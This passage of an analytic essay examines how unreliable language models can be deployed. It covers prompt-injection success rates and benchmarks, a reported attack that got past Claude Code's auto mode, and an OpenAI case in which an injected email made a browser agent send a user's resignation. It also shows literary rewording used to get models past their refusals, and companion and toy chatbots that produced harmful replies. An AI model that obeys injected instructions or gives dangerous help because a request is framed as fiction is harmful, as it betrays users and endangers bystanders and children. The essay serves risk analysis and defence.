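| Claude Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts. Rounding could explain the gap for Claude Fable 5.1, since a published rate of 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, but it can't for GPT-5.6 Sol. An earlier test shows the same pattern over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100, while the formula predicts 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

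The most likely reason is that some scenarios are more vulnerable than others, and extra attempts help the attacker only in the vulnerable ones. Suppose that Claude Opus 5 was completely safe in 27 of the July benchmark's 28 scenarios, and that each attempt in the other had a 5.6% chance of success. The average success rate across all 28 would be 0.2% for one attempt. Within 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding in the vulnerable scenario, which brings the average to 2.1%. This is close to the measured 2.0%, even though the example treats attempts as independent.

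The real results were probably less extreme than this, but another of Anthropic's July tests came out almost exactly this way. Shade made 2,800 attempts on Claude Opus 5 in 14 scenarios where the model controlled a computer through its screen. About 15 attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, those successes would have fallen in about nine of them.

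An average attack success rate may not describe any actual deployment, because some deployments are nearly immune and others fail within a few attempts. The office agent that always fails the same two tasks shows a similar pattern. An operator who sees a rate of 2% can only find out whether their own deployment is one of the vulnerable ones by testing it.

The formula can also underestimate the danger, because it holds only if the chance of success is the same on every attempt. That is roughly true when a benchmark replays stored attacks, but an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

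Some attackers don't care which target they hit. If someone sends a malicious email to a million people whose agents read their mail, and the attack succeeds 0.1% of the time on average, the expected number of hijacked agents is 1,000. But copies of a model share their weaknesses, so the attempts aren't independent, and one email might hijack almost none of the agents or a very large share of them.

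### Can developers solve prompt injection?

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with Claude Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025, called prompt injection "far from a solved problem". In Anthropic's tests, its adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0% of attempts against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) states that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company compared it to scams and social engineering, which people have reduced but never ended. OpenAI's automated attacker found an attack in which a user asked a browser agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a malicious email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI used this attack to train a more resistant model. It expects that continuing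 to find and fix attacks will make them harder and more expensive, but will never guarantee protection.

Seven months later, the results for Claude Opus 5 made some observers more optimistic. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the absence of successful attacks in 129 scenarios with OpenAI's statement. It also noted that the attack success rate was zero only with auto mode on.

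Models have become much better at resisting attacks. On Anthropic's browser test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell by almost 90% from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5, and with safeguards, no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded. Most real attackers are also weaker than the ones in these tests. Someone who posts a malicious instruction on a web page and hopes that an agent will read it cannot watch the agent respond and try 200 times.

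But even with a result of zero in 129 scenarios, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. This follows from a standard statistical rule that if an event never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. The ten attempts at each scenario add less information than 1,290 independent trials would, because attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

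Even this limit applies only to new attacks of the same kind as those in the test. In the September version of the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks that testers had first developed against the older Claude Opus 4.7. Auto mode again stopped all of them for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, but let one through for Claude Fable 5. Reusing attacks makes this closer to a fixed test than an adaptive one, and Nasr and colleagues showed how much results can differ between the two.

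*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), by the security researcher Johann Rehberger (wunderwuzzi), reports that a targeted attack succeeded in 60–80% of a small number of attempts. An earlier evaluation of the same product, commissioned by Anthropic, had found a success rate of 0.00%. Both results can be correct, because the evaluation tried 72 scenarios ten times each and Rehberger used a different attack.

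The two sides also mean different things by "solved". If "solved" means prevented with certainty, as SQL injection can be, OpenAI's view holds up, since nobody has found an equivalent fix for language models. A lower attack success rate cannot refute that view, because it is measured on known attacks and doesn't guarantee that unknown ones will fail.

Prompt injection may be nearly solved for some uses by the weaker standard of how often attacks succeed in practice. If an agent browses public websites, has strong safeguards and holds nothing a skilled attacker would want, its operator can reasonably plan for very few successful attacks. If the agent can move large sums or read valuable secrets, someone may spend weeks looking for an attack that works, and the operator should assume they will eventually find one.

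## What decides whether a use can bear those failures?

Whether a deployment is worth running also depends on what the work is worth and what a failure costs. For one use of a model, such as one conversation or one invoice, the net value is

*v* − *c* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

Here *v* is the benefit after paying to run the model, *c* is the cost of checking, and *p* is the probability that the model fails. The share of failures caught in time is *d*, and *L* is the average loss from a failure that nobody catches in time.

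Suppose reading an invoice automatically saves $2 of a clerk's time, the model misreads one total in 100, and an uncaught misreading costs $90. Without a check, the net value is $2 − $0.90 = $1.10. A program that adds up the invoice's lines costs almost nothing to run. If it catches 95% of the misreadings, the net value rises to about $1.96.

More checking saves money as long as it costs less than the losses it prevents. Misreadings cost 90 cents per invoice on average, so a check that costs more than that loses money even if it catches every misreading. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a similar rule for chains of agents in which each works from the previous one's output. Checking an agent's input catches only the errors it inherits, so even a perfect check is worth little if most errors arise in the agent's own work.

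The loss *L* is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) calls it the price of error and defines it as what the organization using the model would pay to avoid one mistake. The paper suggests about $1 for an online shop's search engine and over $100 for medical notes. For medical diagnosis, it assumes that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, one in 100,000 leads to a malpractice lawsuit, two-thirds of lawsuits follow a real error, and a lawsuit costs $500,000. One error in 1,500 then leads to a lawsuit, so the price of an error is $333.

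Zellinger and Thomson conclude that organizations automating meaningful work should usually buy the strongest model available, because mistakes cost far more than computing. On hard mathematics problems, reasoning models were better value than cheaper models once a mistake cost more than one cent, if waiting time didn't matter. This advice assumes that the cost of a mistake is fixed, but an operator can often change it.

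### A refund agent

In this example with assumed numbers, a shop's agent handles complaints and can pay refunds. It saves the shop $4 per conversation after subtracting the cost of checking its work. In 1% of conversations it makes an uncaught mistake that costs $60, so the shop nets an average of $4 − $0.60 = $3.40 per conversation.

Then a customer finds wording that makes the agent pay refunds it shouldn't, and shares it online. The trick works in a further 10% of conversations and costs the shop $500 each time. This adds an average loss of $50 per conversation, so the shop now loses an average of $46.60 on each one. With 10,000 conversations a day, the shop goes from gaining $34,000 daily to losing $466,000.

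Now suppose the payment software caps every loss at $20. The agent still fails in 11% of conversations, but these failures cost only $2.20 per conversation on average, so the agent gains $1.80 per conversation.

A limit on loss can matter more than a better model. To reach $1.80 without the cap, the shop would need a model that cut successful attacks from 10% of conversations to 0.32%, about a thirtyfold improvement. The model would also have to resist any new tricks customers found, while the cap limits the loss even when a new trick works.

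With the cap, a customer who is owed $80 must wait for a person. If the agent hands over 30% of conversations, saves nothing on them and loses as much as before, its gain falls from $1.80 to $0.60. A cap on each conversation doesn't stop one customer from starting fifty of them. Even with the cap, the agent loses money once attacks succeed in more than 19% of conversations, so the shop also needs limits per customer and per day.

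OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends this approach and uses a similar example. Companies expect customers to mislead human support workers sometimes, so they use ordinary software to limit the refunds a worker can give each customer. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls they would put on a person in the same job. It also warns that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognizing one can be as hard as recognizing a lie.

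### Where the formula breaks down

An average is a poor guide when a single loss could ruin the operator. Suppose an agent earns a small firm $5 per task and has a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2 million on each task. The expected loss is $2 per task, so the firm gains $3 per task on average. But a firm with $100,000 in the bank would not survive a $2 million loss, so it could not make up the money on later tasks. The average also depends heavily on a probability that is very hard to measure. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the firm loses $15 per task on average.

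The formula also leaves out who bears the loss. Zellinger and Thomson's $333 is the average lawsuit cost of a wrong diagnosis and doesn't include the harm to the patient. By their numbers, 1,499 of every 1,500 errors lead to no lawsuit and so add nothing to the price. The payments writer Patrick McKenzie, in *The optimal amount of fraud is non-zero*, describes firms in which others bear the losses as able to "spend other people's risk budgets". Bank transfers are an example. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking authority, reports that customers bore about 85% of the losses from credit-transfer fraud in 2024, mostly because scammers had tricked them into paying.

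Counting everyone's losses would correct the total, but it would not change who bears them. A use that earns its operator $10 and costs a bystander $9 has a positive net value, even though the bystander may never have agreed to it.

Small harms are easy to overlook. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes a test in which the startup Oumi found that 91% of the AI-written answers Google places above its search results were accurate. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so Oumi calculated that it gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. That estimate assumes that ordinary searches resemble the test and that each one produces an AI answer. Google objected that the test contained mistakes and did not reflect what people search for.

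Even a tenth of Oumi's figure would be millions of wrong answers an hour. Most do readers very little harm, and many readers never notice them, so an operator may record no loss. But if 50 million wrong answers an hour each do one cent of harm, the total is $500,000 an hour. The formula can account for this harm if somebody estimates *L* honestly. It is less suitable if the harms compound, for example when people repeat a false answer on websites that search engines then use as sources.

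### Five questions to ask of any use

Early advice tended to sort uses by type of task. Around 2024, Microsoft's *Security guidance for Large Language Models* recommended low-stakes applications with human oversight. Microsoft's *Understanding LLMs*, which still took GPT-3 as its example, listed stories, essays and summaries as suitable, and advised against showing a model's output directly to the public. That rule would exclude a harmless story game. The terms of the formula suggest five more useful questions:

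1. Is the loss bounded?
2. Can it be undone?
3. Is checking cheap?
4. Who can reach the input, and what would they gain?
5. Do failures strike all copies at once?

A loss is limited only if something other than the model enforces the limit. For contactless bank cards in Britain, for example, the usual limits are £100 per payment and at most £300 in total before the customer must enter a PIN, according to UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body. *Proposed contactless changes could increase convenience for consumers* (2025), from the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, puts contactless fraud at about 1.3p per £100 spent, against 6p for all unauthorised fraud. The limits are probably not the only reason for the lower rate, since a thief also needs the card itself. For an agent without such limits, David C advises assuming that an attacker could do anything that direct access to its tools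 would allow.

Undoing a loss is different from compensating for it. Restoring a deleted file from a backup undoes the loss, but refunding a stolen payment only moves the loss from the customer to a bank or shop, while the thief keeps the money. Nothing can make a leaked medical record secret again.

Checking is easy when it takes much less work than doing the task, but it can become harder even as a model improves. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the accuracy of Google's AI answers in Oumi's test rose from 85% to 91%. But the share of correct answers whose linked pages did not fully support them also rose, from 37% to 56%, so readers were less likely to be able to confirm a correct answer from its links.

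Anyone whose writing a model reads can reach its input. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship, and The Star reports that a day later Google's AI answer ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists. Germain gained only a good story, but a company could use the same method to promote its products. Attackers also try harder when they can gain more. Fewer people will bother with a trick that earns $20 than with one that earns $500, so the refund cap probably reduces the number of attacks as well as their cost.

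When copies of a model fail together, the worst day can be much worse even if the average loss is the same. If the refund agent makes independent mistakes in 1% of 10,000 daily conversations, at $60 each, the shop loses about $6,000 every day. If instead every conversation goes wrong on one day in 100 and none do on the other days, the average is still $6,000 a day, but the bad day costs $600,000.

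Buying models from several companies only partly solves this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites two studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. The forecasting result is weaker evidence than it looks, because all sensible forecasters err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

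Shared errors can also harm people outside any one deployment. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates employers who screen job applications with the same model or with different ones. If all the employers use the same model, an applicant it misjudges may be rejected by all of them.

The table applies the questions to seven uses in their common forms.

| Use | Loss bounded? | Can it be undone? | Checking cheap? | Who can reach the input, and for what gain? | Do copies fail together? |
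|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story game | Yes, a spoiled session | Yes, replay the scene | Yes, the player sees the text | The player, for almost nothing | Yes, but each loss is tiny |
| Proof assistant | Yes, wasted computing | Yes, discard the proof | Yes, a program checks it | Usually only its user, for little | Yes, but the checker rejects bad proofs |
| Bulk labelling | Usually, if only totals matter | Yes, label again | Yes, by sampling | Authors of the texts, to shift the totals | Yes, so a shared bias does not average out |
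| Coding assistant | Depends on what the code controls | Usually before release, not always after | Partly, through tests and review | Authors of code it reads, for access to systems | Yes, the same flaw can enter many programs |
| Refund agent | Only with a cap | Partly, if the shop can recover the money | Not for every conversation | Any customer, for money | Yes, customers can share a trick |
| Email agent | No, if it can read secrets and send mail | No, once a secret is out | Only if its owner reads each message before sending | Anyone with the address, for secrets or money | Yes, one email can go to millions |
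| Reactor controller | No | No | Rarely in the time available | Few people, but with sabotage as the prize | Yes, if the backup uses a similar model |

The same model could be used for all seven uses in the table. The answers can't be added into a score, because one bad answer may be harmless or decisive depending on the others. Copies of a story game can all fail together without serious harm, but easy checking doesn't make up for a reactor accident that the check missed. Changing the design can also change the answers. For instance, if an email agent can write drafts but not send them, its owner has a chance to stop a leak.

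### Is a 99% defence good enough?

Simon Willison argues that a filter which works 99% of the time is no good for security. That standard would rule out many of these uses. Willison (2025) adds that a programmer who makes a mistake in guarding against SQL injection can fix it and be fully protected again. If that protection were only 99% effective, he argues, nothing people do online that relies on SQL databases would be safe.

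The Economist suggested that AI engineers copy Victorian builders, who couldn't trust the quality of their iron and so made their structures stronger than necessary. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison (2025) mostly agrees with this approach to unreliable models, but not for security.

Payment fraud is a counterexample. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* states that in 2025 the industry stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, meaning payments the account holder did not approve. The other 30p got through, yet cards remain useful. Card fraud came to about 5.7p per £100 spent, and banks refund almost all the victims.

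McKenzie argues that a business should not aim for zero fraud. An online shop could stop most fraud by insisting on meeting every customer in person, but it would also lose most of its customers. Businesses that sell software or video games can have profit margins above 90%, so they tolerate far more fraud than computer sellers, who lose an expensive machine to each fraudulent order.

Card fraud is bearable partly because a typical theft is small. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025. A defence that stops 99% of attempts is adequate if a success earns $20, because an attempt is then worth 20 cents on average, which may not cover the trouble of opening a new account. If a success earns a file that someone would buy for $100,000, an attempt is worth $1,000 and the same defence is nearly useless. The attacker needs about 100 attempts on average, and the first success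 can't be undone.

Scams that trick people into sending money themselves are more like prompt injection than fraud with stolen cards is, because the attacker deceives someone with the authority to pay. They are also harder to contain. According to UK Finance, losses from these scams rose 19% in 2025 to £576 million, about £2,300 per case, and victims got back about 61% of the money. Warnings help less when the victim trusts the person being paid.

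The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to comparing prompt injection with scams, because people can learn to recognize scams, whereas fixing a model is the developer's job. It argues that the comparison makes it seem acceptable for agents to be fooled because people are. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't show that the losses would be unbearable. A stronger reason for caution is that scammers usually have to persuade victims one at a time, while one injection may work on many copies of an agent.

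In practice, Willison and OpenAI recommend similar protections. Willison would usually remove the agent's ability to send stolen data to an attacker, and OpenAI would limit what an agent can do after an attack succeeds. Ordinary software can enforce either restriction, even if the model is completely fooled. Agents are harder to protect when their job requires the dangerous ability, as with an assistant that reads private mail and sends replies unsupervised. A defence that stops 99% of attacks is not enough for such an assistant if the mailbox contains anything an attacker would try a hundred times to get.

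## Is interactive fiction a safe use for an unreliable model?

In interactive fiction, the player's actions change the story. Early computer games of this kind accepted a few typed commands, such as "open door", and replied with text a writer had prepared. A game built on a language model accepts any sentence and generates its reply during play.

Interactive fiction is arguably a safe use because a story has no outside fact for the model to get wrong. If the model says that a dragon left at midnight, that becomes true in the story, whereas a timetable can disprove what it says about a train. The player also sees every sentence and can reject any that doesn't fit, and someone who tricks the model mostly spoils their own game. A private story game therefore does well on most of the five questions in the previous section.

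The best-known example is AI Dungeon, which the Utah startup Latitude launched in December 2019. According to the game's guidebook, the model reads the last part of the story and generates text likely to follow it. Players type what their character does or says, or write some of the narration themselves. If they dislike a reply, they can undo the turn, ask for another reply or edit the text, according to the game's introduction for new players.

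Latitude can also discard text with little loss, as Redwood could in its story-continuation experiment. According to AI Dungeon's current policy, the software generates several replies to each input, so if a filter rejects one, the player gets another.

### Who keeps the score?

A story establishes its own facts as it develops. *PAYADOR* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2025) shows an exchange with AI Dungeon from April 2024 in which the player's inventory held a pistol and a police badge. When the player reached for a bazooka, the game replied that there wasn't one. The player then claimed to take the bazooka from the right pocket of the bag, and the game accepted the claim.

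A model that gives away weapons may delight someone who just wants a story with a bazooka in it, but if players have to find or buy their weapons, it makes the rest of the game pointless.

The usual remedy is to have the model write the prose and ordinary code track the state of the game. PAYADOR stores a list of places, items and characters, including what each character carries. On each turn, the model receives the relevant part of this list with the player's sentence and proposes changes, which the code checks against the list. When a player said they were leaving a bazooka on the floor, the model accepted this and narrated the bazooka falling. The false sentence appeared on the screen, but the code found no bazooka in the player's inventory and left the game's records unchanged. On the next turn, the model received a fresh description of the world with no bazooka in it.

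This protects only what the code checks. In another test, the model let a player into a locked kitchen without a key, and nothing in the code prevented it.

*Orchestrated Reality* (Huang, Li and Fang, 2026) describes a stricter design. Every change the model proposes must have the right format, affect only things the character may alter, and obey the rules of the game. Even so, one character's missing finger moved from the left hand to the right and back during a 24-turn session, because the records didn't include which hand it was on. About five people have tried the system informally, and the researchers have not yet run their planned player study.

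Latitude uses the same division of labour in Voyage, a role-playing platform it launched in April 2026. In *Voyage Launches the First AI-Native RPG Platform*, Latitude states that a rule engine tracks health, possessions, money and geography so that the model can't invent them. The company is describing its own product and gives no error rate. *CriticaLLM* (2026), an automated game master for Dungeons & Dragons, relies partly on a language model to judge whether players are following the rules. A model is more flexible than code, but a player who can manipulate the narrator may be able to manipulate the judge too.

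Developers can also avoid running the model during play. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 papers on computer-controlled characters. In one system, a model writes several versions of each line of dialogue before the game's release, and a simple algorithm chooses among the approved versions during play. The characters won't have a reply to everything a player might say, but the developers know every possible line in advance.

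### Which mistakes do players mind?

Some designers use a model's inventions as part of the game. In *Reconceptualizing LLM-Induced Hallucinations as Game Features*, Vi, Chen and colleagues (2025) recommend both keeping conversations short and revealing few facts, so that the model has little to contradict, and setting the game in a world where odd behaviour seems natural.

In the comedy game *Suck Up!*, the player is a vampire who tries to talk their way into people's houses, and every conversation takes place on a doorstep. In a popular livestream, a player claimed to be a resident's nephew and, when asked for a surname, gave the resident's surname. The character accused the player of making it up and ended the conversation. The audience laughed at the reply, which may have been plausible suspicion from the character or a failure by the model to link the matching surnames.

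Vi and colleagues base their argument on three games that suit it, and they didn't measure how players in general react. They expect the approach to work best in single-player stories that tolerate ambiguity. In multiplayer games, details the model invents could give players inconsistent versions of the world or make the game seem unfair, and in educational games they could teach people falsehoods.

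Players mind contradictions more than invented details. Mian and colleagues found that characters based on language models routinely contradict themselves within a single session. In *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (Figueiredo and Elumeze, 2025), ten people played a detective game in which they questioned suspects aloud. The players noticed contradictions and slow replies, but detailed instructions to the model produced no reliable improvement over brief ones. When the researchers later added more structure, a language model acting as judge rated the character who guided the player as more consistent, but the suspects as less believable. Ten players are too few to detect a modest benefit, but the study does not support the idea that longer instructions will fix the problem.

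Contradictions are common when a player pushes against the plot. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 film synopses into interactive stories and had an automated player try to disrupt them, for example by rushing ahead of the plot or making accusations without evidence. The test ended when the narrator contradicted an established fact, broke a rule of the plot or ignored the player's action. The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns in only 42% of stories. If the risk of failure were the same on every turn, it would be about 4% per turn.

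Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2, and the test is harsher than ordinary play, where people can undo a bad turn and continue. Undoing helps less when something depends on the result. If a model's mistake makes someone lose a ranked match, for example, generating a better sentence won't reverse the loss. One of the developers in *Large Language Models in Game Development* (2026) said that "games need some level of predictability to remain fair and playable".

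### When the story affects other people

The argument that interactive fiction is a safe use assumes that what happens in the game has no effect outside it. This assumption failed badly for AI Dungeon in April 2021.

Some players used the game to generate stories about sexual encounters involving children. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI, which supplied the model, discovered this through a new monitoring system and told Latitude to act. Latitude's later account, AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, says the company noticed such stories being published and approached OpenAI itself. Latitude then rushed out a filter, which Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* reports was released as a test without warning players.

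The filter flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". The software banned some players by mistake, and staff read private stories to check what it had flagged. According to Latitude, many players weren't responsible for the offending text. Both OpenAI's model and Latitude's additional training data contained unsafe material, so the model sometimes introduced it unprompted, and some players lost their accounts because of it.

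At about the same time, a player found a security flaw that exposed every story in the game. The player analysed 188,000 adventures and found sexually explicit wording in 31%. This word count is a poor measure of what the stories depicted, but it shows how much private material the flaw had exposed. The game's rating in Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6, according to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*.

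Undoing a sentence didn't help players once a stranger had read it. Much of the damage also came from Latitude's response rather than from the stories. The company stopped reading private stories in August 2021. It now doesn't moderate unpublished single-player stories or punish players for them, but an automatic limit prevents the model from generating content that promotes the sexual exploitation of children.

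Four years later, Epic Games gave its shooting game Fortnite a Darth Vader who could talk with players. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and that Epic had added instructions and filters covering subjects such as sex and politics. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* reports that players tricked him into using slurs on the day of his release in May 2025. Epic told journalists it had issued a fix within 30 minutes, according to Aftermath. Epic also added a parental control and warned players that they would lose access to the character if they kept provoking him.

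This joke reached other players, many of them young, and embarrassed the character's owners. But the harm was limited and brief. One trick could work on every copy of Vader, but Epic could also change every copy at once. Even after the fix, players kept finding ways to get offensive remarks out of him.

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed a labour complaint because Fortnite's production company had replaced performers' work without bargaining over it. The dispute would have arisen even if the AI Vader had been perfectly reliable.

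### Toys and companions

Small children are much less able than adults to recognize a bad answer, and they can't undo what a talking toy says. In *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund tested toys that converse using language models. Kumma, a teddy bear that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, told testers where to find knives and matches, and in longer conversations it discussed sexual topics in detail. Its maker, FoloToy, withdrew the bear and soon put it back on sale after a safety review.

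The testers were adults who raised these subjects on purpose, and they tried only a few toys, so their results show that such failures can happen but not how often children encounter them. Of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed, only two described systems with safeguards that operate while the character is talking. One of these systems was for children, and its developers hadn't tested it against people trying to make it misbehave.

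The argument that interactive fiction is safe fails most seriously when a player comes to rely on a character as a friend. Character.AI let people talk with characters that other users had designed, and many used it for company. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character based on one from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October.

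Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times article *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?* (2024) that Setzer knew the character wasn't a real person. A notice in the chat also stated that everything the characters said was made up. When Setzer wrote openly about suicide, the character argued against it. In their last exchange, he wrote instead about coming home to the character, and it urged him to come. That line would be unremarkable in a romance, but it was dangerous because of Setzer's situation, which the messages in that exchange gave little sign of.

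Other families also sued. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters and offered them a more structured form of interactive fiction instead. In January 2026, the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the harm.

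Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The lawsuits may not explain the bankruptcy, but it turned users' conversations into an asset to be sold. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes the states' objections. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, which a court must still approve. Character.AI said in its auction announcement that the service will continue and that user data will go with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults who had confided in a fictional friend could not have known who would later own what they wrote.

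### How much harm do companions do?

Most people who use these products come to no apparent harm, and many value them. One AI Dungeon player told Wired that they had written more than a million words with the model's help and discovered unfamiliar sides of themselves. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues report experiments in which talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The experiments measured short-term effects in adults, so they don't show how years of use would affect a teenager.

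404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if the other 7% had all used AI companions, nearly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship.

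The survey can't show whether AI companions make people lonely. Lonely people may be more likely to seek them out, or something else, such as moving to a new town, may lead to both loneliness and companion use. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or assign companions at random.

Counting deaths among users can't settle the question either. Suppose two million teenagers use a service, and ten in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year. About 200 users would die by suicide in a year even if the service had no effect. If the service raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 20 more deaths, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Individual deaths therefore don't prove that a service is dangerous overall, and a service could cause deaths without a visible rise in the total.

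In this example, the service would kill 20 teenagers a year even though nearly every user would be unharmed. Anyone who defends it by saying that most users are fine is considering only the average result, and not whether the people exposed could bear the worst harm that could plausibly happen.

### What the law requires

Legislators have acted without waiting for proof of causation. California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human. They must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referring users to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take steps to prevent sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three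 hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar suicide procedure and regular reminders for users of any age.

Reminders are probably the weakest of these measures. Setzer already knew the character wasn't real, so he would have learned nothing from another reminder. The suicide procedures address the danger more directly, but they work only if the software detects distress, and a user who stays in character may never state it plainly.

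SB 243 exempts a video game character that can discuss only matters related to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct. Fortnite's shopkeeper would qualify if the software kept to those limits, but a character in a game that lets the player talk about anything might not. Epic sets similar limits for people who build their own AI characters in Fortnite, prohibiting characters designed to give medical or mental health guidance and characters that act as romantic partners (Fortnite, 2026).

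### A better model can raise the stakes

A story game can also be dangerous because its model gets something right. If a villain in the story explains how to make a poison, a capable model may write instructions that work in real life, whereas a weak model will write something that only sounds like chemistry.

Models are much worse at refusing dangerous requests written in literary form. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models with harmful requests, stated plainly and rewritten in literary or scholarly styles. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the plain requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models did best on the rewritten requests, giving unsafe answers to 16.73% of them, while the rate for several other developers was above 65%. For requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, the overall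 rate was about 57%.

These figures come from models tested directly, without the filters that a game might add. Three language models judged most of the answers, and an answer could count as unsafe even if it contained only information available in a library. The results are therefore more useful for showing that refusals depend on wording than for estimating how many people could get serious help through a game.

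But filtering is harder for a story game than for most products, because villains and weapons belong in its stories. Latitude considered OpenAI's standard filters too restrictive for AI Dungeon, partly because they blocked fantasy violence. A story game's filter has to allow a character to threaten to poison the king but remove a working recipe for poison.

Developers can reduce this risk by using a model that hasn't learned the recipe. In 14 of the papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed, developers had already chosen smaller models, mainly because they reply faster. But smaller models write poorer fiction. One team found that its small model couldn't give characters distinct personalities.

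### When do the stakes stay low?

An unreliable model is a reasonable choice for a story game if the player is an adult who came for a story and the text stays private. Ordinary code should control anything that keeps its value after the session, such as money or rankings. The operator should also be able to change every copy quickly, as Epic did. Under these conditions, a mistake or a trick usually wastes only a few minutes of play.

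The operator must separately check whether the model knows enough to give dangerous help. If it does, a filter must judge whether its instructions would be harmful in the real world, regardless of the story around them. The operator must repeat this check whenever it changes the model, because an upgrade that makes the characters more convincing may also make a villain's chemistry instructions accurate.

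Games for children need stricter limits on what characters can discuss, and developers should test those limits in long conversations, where Kumma did worst. A character that offers friendship or romance shouldn't count as low-stakes merely because it is fictional. Its operator has to respond to signs of distress without having staff read everyone's private stories. Software can offer the player a crisis line without reporting the conversation to anyone, but it will miss some people who need help, which is more serious than spoiling a game.

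## Which uses work because a machine can check every output?

A story game can use an unreliable model because few facts outside the story can contradict its output. In mathematics and programming, an answer can be plainly wrong, but a computer can often detect such errors. The model can then fail many times, as long as the system returns only answers that pass the check.

Checking every output by machine works best when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but a single multiplication confirms that 83 and 97 are right. In a propose-and-check loop, a model proposes an answer and a checker, usually an ordinary program, tests it. If the answer passes, the system returns it. Otherwise the system discards it and asks the model again, often including the error message to improve the next attempt's chances.

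### The cost of failing often

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *N* be the expected number of attempts. The system always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − *p* it is then back where it started, so

*N* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*N*, which gives *N* = 1/*p*

A model that succeeds 1% of the time takes 100 attempts on average to succeed, and a 99% chance of at least one success requires 459 attempts. But if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a wrong answer, the system returns no wrong answers, and the model's failures only add time and expense.

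On some tasks, such as the METR tasks that GPT-5 failed every time, *p* may be zero, and then the loop would never end. The operator therefore has to limit the number of attempts and accept that the system will sometimes return nothing. This is acceptable for a mathematician but may not be for a pilot who needs an answer in ten seconds.

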